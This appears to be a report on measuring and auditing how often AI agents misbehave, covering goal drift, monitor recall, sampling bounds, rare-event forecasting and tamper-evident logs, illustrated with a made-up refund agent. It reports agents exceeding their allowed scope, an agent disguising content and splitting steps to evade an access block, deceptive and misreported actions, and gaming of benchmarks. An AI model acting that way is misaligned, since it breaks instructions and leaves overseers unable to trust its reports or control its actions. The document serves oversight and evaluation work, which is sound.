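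The length of the text did not seem to be the main cause of drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most drift scores fell substantially. Scores rose when they filled the history with meaningless replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, similarly reports no clear link between breakdowns in long simulated vending runs and the model's context filling up.

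*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test, which had used models from 2024, with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when a newer model took over a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this across the trading tests. If a shop replaces its model halfway through a backlog, the new model could therefore continue the old one's drift, so an auditor should record such handovers. Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting once the prompt said that the whole budget included stocks it already held.

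Drift need not be towards something harmful. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout, while comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. Under one rule, GPT-5 mini had to save time by skipping a repeated security check. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The owner might welcome the extra security, but the agent still broke an instruction that was in force.

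Saebo and colleagues also show why an auditor should record intention separately. They counted violations with a program that searched the code for fixed patterns, then used a second model to find only the deliberate ones. In the privacy tests, the pattern search found violations by Grok Code Fast 1 under all four conditions, but the second model found deliberate ones under only one. The rest may have happened because Grok lacked the ability to avoid them. If an auditor counts the action first and then notes any written evidence of intention, a disagreement about motive doesn't change the total.

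*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) also objects to single drift scores, arguing that they combine failures that need different repairs. In one such failure, the intention is missing from the text the model receives later in the run. The auditor can check whether the refund policy was still in the refund agent's context when the agent broke it.

### What to divide the count by

A count needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In an example with made-up numbers, the shop runs two versions of its agent 1,000 times each and counts how often each one gets round a block.

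| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 20 | 40 |
| Per 100 runs | 2 | 4 |
| Per 1,000 tool calls (10,000 and 50,000 calls) | 2 | 0.8 |
| Per hour of work (50 and 100 hours) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Per block met (40 and 400 blocks) | 50% | 10% |

Version B causes twice as many events for the same number of claims, which matters to customers and to the staff who repair the damage. But it runs into ten times as many blocks and respects most of them, so it is much less likely to get round any given block. The rate per hour helps the shop plan how many people it needs to watch the agent. The rate per tool call is the easiest to calculate but also the easiest to misread, because an agent can lower it by making many harmless calls.

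For an audit of objectives, the rate per opportunity is the most informative, since it shows what the agent does when it has a choice. It is also the hardest to obtain, because a log records when a system refused a request but may not record every shortcut the agent could have taken. Cao and colleagues solved this by building a tempting shortcut into each of 648 tasks. The more capable models took a forbidden step in 43% to 61% of runs, though they say this does not estimate how often agents do so in ordinary use. On 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded without a violation, so the shortcut was usually unnecessary. However, in a human check of 20 tasks, the permitted route was judged feasible in only 70%.

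An auditor also needs the completion rate beside the violation rate, because an agent that refuses or abandons most of its work has few chances to misbehave. In their results, Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed just 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs, but only 40% were both complete and within bounds.

Rates per run also depend on how long the runs are. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found, in 10,664 runs, that success fell steadily with length on any task that was not trivial for the model, and that passing at the usual test length gave almost no indication of performance twenty steps later. An auditor should therefore group runs by length before comparing months. Rates also depend on the software around the model. In *SNARE* (2026), the share of scenarios in which a coding agent took unauthorised actions ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% across combinations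 of agent software and model, so a rate measured for a model in one product does not carry over to another.

### How much agents do unsupervised

To interpret any of these rates, an auditor needs to know how much agents do without a person checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. An auditor who read only typical turns would see little of the longer work, in which drift has time to develop.

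Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface by customers' agents. It estimated that 73% had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. The 0.8% is a rate per call, and the rate per run would be higher. If the calls in a run were independent, a run of 100 would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). Anthropic could not measure the actual share of runs that include one because it had no reliable way to link calls into runs. Sampling by call also gives a run with 200 calls 20 times the weight of a run with ten. A Claude model classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the 73% is probably too high.

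### Severity, near misses and requests for permission

An auditor reports counts at each level of severity, because ten trivial events do not add up to one serious event. The shop could grade harm by the money or rights a customer lost and by whether staff can restore them. Concealment needs a separate scale. An agent that openly pays a $150 refund against policy costs the shop more than one that withholds $8 and falsifies the case note, but the falsified note is stronger evidence of a problem that could recur without anyone noticing.

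The auditor also counts near misses, which are attempts that would have met one of the definitions if a safeguard or the agent itself had not stopped them. Suppose the refund agent tries to open a stranger's order and the database blocks it. If the shop has just tightened its permissions, completed violations will fall even though the agent tries just as often, so the auditor needs the count of attempts to see that the agent's tendency has not changed.

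An agent that meets a block should ask for permission rather than work around it. An audit counts these requests because the auditor otherwise cannot tell an agent that asks from one that never meets a block. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to get approval or confirmation 11% of the time and to request missing credentials or access another 12%.

An agent can ask for approval too often. Simon Willison, a software developer, warns of confirmation fatigue, in which people asked to click "OK" every few steps stop considering what they approve. Anthropic's figures show that users move away from step-by-step approval as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared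 with 5% for newer users. A fall in requests may therefore mean that the agent has stopped asking or that a person has changed a setting, and the log should record which.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports the company's own figures. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, and passes suspicious cases to people.

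Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-level alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. The alert rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents misbehaved in ordinary work.

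An agent that received the error "Access is denied" tried several ways to evade the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that none looked wrong by itself, but finally chose a permitted approach. The attempts fit the definition of getting round a block, and the final choice made the case a near miss. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

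The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and it found others. This is limited evidence that it catches most violations, because employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a well-hidden violation. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in open-ended use, a problem that needs the statistical corrections described in the next section. The monitor also does not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in custom or local set-ups. If that share refers to runs and the total was 20 million, up to about 20,000 runs went unmonitored, and they may not have resembled the rest.

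Commenters on the disclosure raised the same doubt about employees' reports and asked for tests with attacks designed to evade the monitor. They also asked why a model that might be scheming should be trusted to report on similar models. One of the OpenAI researchers replied that older models also read the runs. OpenAI had also stated that it had seen no motives beyond the original task. A commenter suggested that the evidence supported a narrower claim, that the agents did not seem to care about anything after the task ended, and the researcher agreed.

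OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that later that year, limited internal use of a model trained for longer tasks produced failures that the company's tests before release had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs. It now argues that safeguards should check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. The lamp claim calls for the same check, because every step in it was allowed.

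### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of the 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each incident for overreach and deception. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines overreach as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a closed test environment. Deception covers steps to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users.

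Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers run from staying within the task's bounds, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents come from that model's own system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model.

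In 25 incidents the agent showed both overreach and deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But this is partly because an agent that had erased its traces would have been less likely to appear in the collection. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

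The collection does not give a rate either. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only those it considered most interesting. Anthropic's system cards supply 21 of the 24 public incidents, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes as much as how its models behave. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies in the wider assessment for which METR began the collection could redact non-public information or withdraw silently, and METR held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions.

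Larger catalogues have the same problem. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists 199 incidents, and those without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Without knowing how many runs took place in each period, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from worse behaviour, wider use or better reporting. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. METR called on companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If companies also published the number of runs and the opportunities for each kind of event, outsiders could begin to calculate rates.

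## How flags and samples become estimates of misbehaviour

A monitor flags some good runs and misses some bad ones. To estimate the rate of bad runs from the number of flags, an auditor has to know how often each kind of error occurs.

Suppose that the refund agent's vendor supplies it to about 600 shops, and that together their copies complete a million runs in four weeks. In one run in 10,000, the agent asks for a second photograph although the first is readable, and then refuses the claim. The monitor has a recall of 80% and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of good runs. (All the figures about the shops in this section are made up.)

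| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good runs | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All runs | about 1,080 | about 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 7% of flagged runs are bad, even though the monitor correctly leaves 99.9% of good runs unflagged, because good runs are far more common than bad ones. About one in 50,000 unflagged runs is bad. The auditor sees only the bottom row of this table and has to work out the rest.

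### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the rate of positive results as the sum of true and false ones. For a monitor with recall R and false-alarm rate F, the flag rate f depends on the true rate p:

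f = R·p + F·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f − F) / (R − F)

In the example, p = (0.00108 − 0.001) / (0.8 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0001, the correct rate of one in 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to models that grade other models' work and estimates R and F from cases with known answers.

The formula works here only because the example supplies the exact false-alarm rate, F. False alarms make up nearly all of the flag rate, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two almost equal numbers. If the auditor believed that F was 0.09%, the formula would give 2.25 bad runs in 10,000, more than twice the true rate. With F at 0.11%, it would give a negative number. To measure F, someone would have to count the false alarms in runs labelled as good. In 10,000 such runs the monitor would raise about ten false alarms, give or take three,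 and an error of three in 10,000 is three times the rate of bad runs that the auditor is trying to estimate. Reducing the error to a tenth of the bad-run rate would take about ten million labelled good runs.

In a real example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which the validation study estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

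The correction often produces negative estimates, as Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to compare points made by different reviewers of scientific papers, sets such estimates to zero. An auditor who did this would appear to report that the agent never misbehaves, when the data are too weak to show how often it does.

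It is usually better to have people read all 1,080 flagged runs. This removes the false alarms and leaves 80 confirmed bad runs. Dividing by the recall gives an estimate of 80 / 0.8 = 100 bad runs, which depends on R but not on F. If the true recall were 40%, there would be 200 bad runs for the same 80 confirmed.

Recall is hard to measure because it requires bad runs that someone found without the monitor's help. It can also be much lower than a company expects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink in *Catching One in Five*. In one batch of 100 generated conversations, the automated gate passed all of them, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't produce a useful estimate when the monitor flags nothing.

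The model behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes had no effect. An auditor should therefore measure the recall of whatever signal the company acts on. The study is small and covers one product, but the pattern in the misses is relevant to the refund agent. The model was better at catching faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic, than faults that depended on several messages. In the lamp case, nothing looks wrong until a reader connects the request on day 27 with the refusal on day 31, so a recall of 80% measured on simpler violations would not apply to it.

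### What a clean sample proves

To find out what the monitor misses, someone has to read runs that it passed. Suppose the auditor reads n of them, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. A clean sample of 1,000 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three unflagged runs in 1,000 are bad. The 998,920 unflagged runs could still include nearly 3,000 bad ones, although in this example they include only 20.

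Financial auditors use the same arithmetic in attribute sampling, where they check whether each item has a required feature, such as a manager's approval on an invoice. They first set a tolerable rate of exceptions, based on what would matter to the people relying on the audit. An audit guide from the inspector general of the US housing department, HUD OIG (2011), accepts a tolerable rate of 5% to 10%, and its sample sizes assume that the auditor will find no exceptions. With a tolerable rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the required sample is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 items.

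| Rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

At five minutes a run, a person would need about five hours to check 59 runs and 25,000 hours to check 300,000. The smaller sample would almost certainly be clean, since 59 runs drawn from the million have a 99.4% chance of containing no bad one, but a clean result would still be compatible with almost 50,000 bad runs in the million. The larger sample would probably contain bad runs, about six at a rate of one in 50,000. A sample can rule out a given rate only if the true rate is well below it.

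Exceptions quickly weaken the conclusion. McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces a table from the American accountants' institute. For a sample of 300 items, the upper limit is 1.0% with no exceptions, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two. Under the AUASB's Australian sampling standard, an item that the auditor cannot test counts as an exception. Two logs without the customer's first photograph in such a sample would therefore raise the upper limit from 1.0% to 2.1%.

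These bounds also assume that the reader recognises every bad run. If the reader notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows how much such assumptions matter when nobody knows what the misbehaviour will look like. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's responses to ChatGPT users for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. If they had been looking for one known kind, and a perfect reader had found none, the upper bound would be about one in 230,000. They claimed only to have ruled out new kinds more common than one in 35,000, because they assumed that their search would notice a new kind only after it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Even this weaker claim assumes that the search never misses anything that appears ten times. The evidence for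 that is one fairly common behaviour that the same method would have caught in an earlier model.

### Sampling by risk

The auditor can find more bad runs with the same effort by sampling more heavily from runs that are more likely to be bad. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged runs include a second request for proof in the last week of the refund window, and 15 of the 20 missed bad runs are among them. The auditor reads one in five of these runs and one in 100 of the others, 19,489 in total. On average, this sample contains about three bad runs, compared with 0.4 in a simple random sample of the same size.

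Simply dividing the bad runs found by the number read would exaggerate the problem, because the sample contains too many risky cases. The auditor corrects this by weighting each bad run by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number of bad runs = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the bad runs found

where πᵢ is the probability with which the auditor selected run i. A bad run from the risky group counts as five, and one from the rest counts as 100. On average, the estimate is 3 × 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 20, which is correct. But it is correct only on average. In about 95% of samples the auditor would find no bad run outside the risky group and estimate about 15, and in most of the others would find one and estimate about 115. An honest report gives an interval wide enough to cover both possibilities.

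The weights work only if the auditor gives every run a nonzero chance of selection, fixed in advance. The AUASB standard likewise requires that every item have a chance of selection. If the auditor read only risky runs, no weighting could produce an estimate for the rest. Financial auditors often make the chance of selection depend on an item's monetary value, and an auditor of refunds could do the same with claim size.

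Importance sampling, a related method, can be used to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer x by p(x)/q(x), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and altered models would produce it. If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to produce an answer, that answer counts as one fiftieth of an answer. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

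Such estimates matter because a model that answers a question harmlessly once may still give a harmful answer on another try. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. The model's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but over 10,000 tries per question, 74% received at least one harmful answer. The shop's auditor could not use this estimation method, because it requires access to the model's internals. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the question, and harmless rephrasings changed some of the probabilities by several orders of magnitude.

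### Copies of one model

Copies of the refund agent all share the same habits, whereas human clerks each have their own. If the model misreads photographs taken under yellow light, every copy will tend to do so. The copies' random choices may be independent in any given case, but the auditor is mainly uncertain about which kinds of case cause trouble, and reading many similar runs does little to reduce that uncertainty.

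Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If the runs fall into groups of m similar cases, and r measures how strongly outcomes within a group go together, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

With groups of 100 and r = 0.05, the auditor's 300,000 clean runs give about as much information as 50,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from one in 100,000 to roughly one in 17,000. The auditor cannot estimate r from a clean sample, so they have to estimate it from something more common than misbehaviour, such as the monitor's flags, or report the bound for several values of r.

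When a sample contains some bad runs, the auditor can account for the grouping by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this with its 65,704 pairs from only 82 papers. It repeatedly draws 82 papers with replacement and recalculates the result, so the interval reflects how much papers differ. For the refund agent, the groups might be shops or kinds of damage.

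The monitor's errors are also correlated. If it misses a slow stalling tactic in one shop, it will probably miss it in every shop, so its 20 misses may all be of one kind.

### Detecting a change without constant false alarms

Once the auditor has an estimate, the vendor will want to know if the rate rises, and raw flags are a poor guide to that. If the rate of bad runs doubled, the monitor would raise 80 more flags in four weeks, but a rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because customers had started sending longer messages, would add 100. Confirmed bad runs are a much clearer guide, since a doubling would take them from 80 to 160.

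Frequent checks produce more false alarms. An auditor who tests six kinds of event every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect about 16 a year (6 × 52 × 0.05), and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. A stricter limit, such as three standard deviations above the average, makes false alarms rare, but moderate changes then take longer to notice. If the average is 20 confirmed bad runs a week, that limit is about 33, and a lasting rise to 30 could go unnoticed for a month.

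A cumulative sum, a method from factory quality control, detects lasting changes by adding up small excesses. Each week the auditor updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 25)

where xₜ is the week's count of confirmed bad runs and 25 is halfway between the normal 20 and the 30 that would cause concern. In normal weeks the total stays near zero. If the count rises to 30, the total grows by about five a week and passes a limit of 10 in about the third week. The auditor chooses the limit by simulating several years of normal counts and checking how often the total would cross it by chance.

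Auditors should estimate normal variation from the agent's own history, because real counts vary more than counts of independent events would. Williams and colleagues found that rates for many kinds of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions during deployment may explain part of this. The monitor can also change. An auditor can check for this by putting a fixed set of labelled runs through the monitor after every update. If the share it flags has changed, the old recall figure no longer applies.

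### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

An auditor may want to know about failures too rare to have appeared in any sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test question produces the bad behaviour, even when no sampled response shows it. They then forecast rare failures from how the highest probabilities grow as the number of questions increases.

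In their model, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the worst of 100 questions produces the behaviour with probability 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 with probability 1%. The negative logarithm has then fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or to two thirds of its earlier value. Two more tenfold increases take it to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the worst of 10,000 questions should have a probability of about 5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

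Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts of the worst question were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the questions, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

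Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good enough to choose between releasing a model and testing it further, but not to report a rate. The line depends on the ten highest probabilities in the test set, and the method assumes that future questions resemble past ones. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked was a thousandfold. Their tests of misaligned actions used multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about long runs with tools. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends rare-event estimation to ten open models and two leading commercial ones, but only for one kind of failure, excessive use of computing resources.

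Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour before a release by having the new model write the next response in real conversations that users had with its predecessor. They could compare this method with OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts in some of the cases where a rate later changed by at least half. In those cases, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The method's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

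### One deliberate act

Suppose the agent creates a staff login for itself and hides it in one of the million runs. An auditor who reads 300,000 runs at random has a 70% chance of not reading that run. Williams and colleagues likewise warn that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

Deliberate misbehaviour also undermines the assumptions behind the estimates, in two ways that a larger sample would not fix. An agent that conceals what it did may fool even a reader who opens the right log. If an agent misbehaves only when it gains access it has never had before, its rate of misbehaviour in every past sample is zero, and there may be no near-failures from which to forecast.

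Risk-based selection helps if the auditor can identify the opportunity for misbehaviour. For example, if the logs record what the agent was able to do, the auditor could read every run in which it was able to create a login. The vendor could also remove that permission altogether. Neither step covers ways of misbehaving that nobody has thought of.

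## Logs as audit evidence

An estimate of how often an agent misbehaves relies on reviewers being able to recognize a bad run from its log. This depends on what the log contains, how much of the run it covers and who could have altered it. An outside auditor also lacks the operator's knowledge of how the agent was configured at the time of the run.

### What a stranger needs to reconstruct a run

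Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into what the agent received, what it did and what it delivered at the end. The first part can be hard to record because some of an agent's instructions come from the company that uses it, some from the software that connects the model to its tools, and some from the model's vendor. It can therefore be difficult to establish afterwards exactly what the model received.

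A log for the refund agent would need at least the following entries. Without each entry, nobody could answer the question in the last column about a claim like the one for the lamp.

| What the log holds | At the refund shop | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Model version, policy text in force that day, tools available | Did the agent break its instructions, or follow an older version? |
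| Inputs | The customer's messages and the photograph itself | Was the first photograph readable? |
| Each tool call and its result | The order it looked up and the delivery date it got back | Did it count the 30 days from the right date? |
| Permissions | The $150 limit and any approval by staff | Could it have paid this claim without asking? |
| Timing | When each message arrived and when the agent acted | Did the first photograph wait unread for three days? |
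| Changes of state | The order record before and after the run | Did the customer get her money, or only a promise of it? |

Failed attempts belong in the log too. In Nian and colleagues' example of the agent that emails a customer, suppose a policy check blocked the first draft and a person then approved a modified one. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the first draft passed or the agent reworded a blocked draft to get it through. A missing entry is also ambiguous. A log with no approval may mean that nobody approved the email or that the software doesn't record approvals. Marking the start and end of each phase would help distinguish these cases, but the paper treats this as an open problem.

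These entries are enough to reconstruct a run. Continuing one from the middle takes more, including a copy of the environment.

### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions of auditability from the verdict an audit should deliver. That verdict covers an action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part requires something different from the record.

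| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances, including retries, approvals and handovers | Share of the run's phases on record |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied | Share of rules that the record is sufficient to decide |
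| Responsibility attribution | Which person or component caused it | Share of actions with a complete chain from user to tool |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have altered the record | Four levels, from no protection to digital signatures |

The first dimension has two measures because a log can include every action and still be of little use. Suppose a run contains ten actions that matter, and the log records the tool, arguments and time for nine of them, but not the result. Coverage is 90%, and each recorded action has three of the four necessary fields, yet an auditor cannot tell from the log which delivery date the agent saw.

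If a log omits a field that a rule depends on, no number of other logged events can make up for it, and the paper gives a short proof of this. A company therefore has to write its audit criteria before it designs its log.

The framework covers only rules that a program can check, such as a rule that a particular tool requires prior approval. Deciding whether a photograph is readable takes judgement, and detecting whether an agent tends to refuse takes many runs, so a log could score well on all five dimensions without establishing the agent's objective. Each company also sets its own pass marks for the measures, so a claim that an agent is "auditable" means little unless the company publishes those marks.

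Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for their position, some of it from their own earlier work. The first is a scan that reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, in six well-known open-source agent projects. They argue that projects with such basic gaps are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a scan for security flaws doesn't measure the quality of logs.

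Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, decides whether to allow each call and writes a signed record of the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. That delay is too small to justify not keeping such records. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it is better at recording which component made a call than at recording the chain of requests that led to it.

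The third concerns missing logs. If several agents hide a statistical signal in the text they generate, an auditor with the key can estimate which agent wrote each passage. When the researchers removed all the agents' names, this method's attribution accuracy was about 21% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The tests used four to six agents, so if accuracy here means the share of text attributed to the right agent, random guessing would do about as well. Information recovered this way also cannot show whether an agent followed a rule.

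### What outcome scores hid

A shop that already knows how its cases ended might wonder why anyone should read the logs. Kirgis and colleagues took up this question with τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow a policy document. The usual score, pass^5, estimates how often the agent would succeed in all of five attempts at a task:

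pass^5 = (1/T) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

T is the number of tasks, cᵢ is the number of the agent's nᵢ attempts at task i that succeeded, and C(c, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from c. The score is strict, since an agent that got eight of ten attempts right on every task would score 56/252, or about 22%.

Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 20.8% on 50 tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every model failed, and for tasks that more capable models failed more often, since both patterns suggest a defective task. Two other models then read the logs without knowing the official grade and judged whether the agent deserved to pass, and people checked the results. Half of the tasks were defective. In nine the official answer contradicted the policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and eight had errors in the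 database or the grading. On the other 25 tasks the average score was 40.0%.

These averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the discarded tasks, since (40.0 + 1.6)/2 = 20.8. Discarding tasks that nearly every model fails will raise the average even if they are merely difficult, so the doubling is only as reliable as the judgement that each task was broken. Another team had independently found many of the same faults, which is some reassurance.

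The logs also showed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores overall, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. This is a small sample, and both models are old. Still, a shop that compared two refund agents by their share of correct decisions could easily choose the one more likely to give in under pressure.

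Kirgis and colleagues collected similar cases from other tests. Some agents had looked up the answers online, and a scoring fault had made one model appear 16% less capable than it was. All of these cases come from benchmarks, where each task has a recorded correct answer. A shop has no such answers for its real claims, so it can learn even less from outcomes alone.

### Who could have changed the record

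If the agent can write to its own log, the log is partly the agent's own account of what it did. A separate program should therefore record the agent's actions in a place where the agent has no permission to write. The company can usually still edit these files because it owns them. An append-only store accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being deleted or reordered, provided its administrator can be trusted not to bypass it.

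A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same number. In a chain, each entry's hash covers the entry and the previous hash:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, eₜ)

A toy version that uses only the day number of each entry shows the effect. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by ten, adding the day number, and dividing by 97. Someone at the shop then changes the first entry to make it look as though the customer sent the photograph only after the window had closed.

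| Entry | True day | Hash | Day after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First photograph arrives | 27 | 27 | 31 | 31 |
| 2. Agent asks for a sharper one | 27 | 6 | 27 | 46 |
| 3. Agent refuses the claim | 31 | 91 | 31 | 6 |

The change alters every later hash. An auditor who wrote down 91 on the day of the refusal can recalculate the chain, get 6, and know that somebody has edited the record. (With this toy function it would be easy to find other entries that also lead to 91. With a real one it is not.)

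The auditor needs that number from outside the shop. If the shop holds the only copy of the chain, it can change the first entry, recalculate all three hashes and hand over a consistent record. It can also drop the third entry, because the first two still form a valid chain. Digital signatures, the highest level Nian and colleagues define, let a third party check who signed an entry, but a shop that holds the signing key can still sign a false entry. Sending the latest hash to the auditor every hour would limit any undetected rewriting to the past hour.

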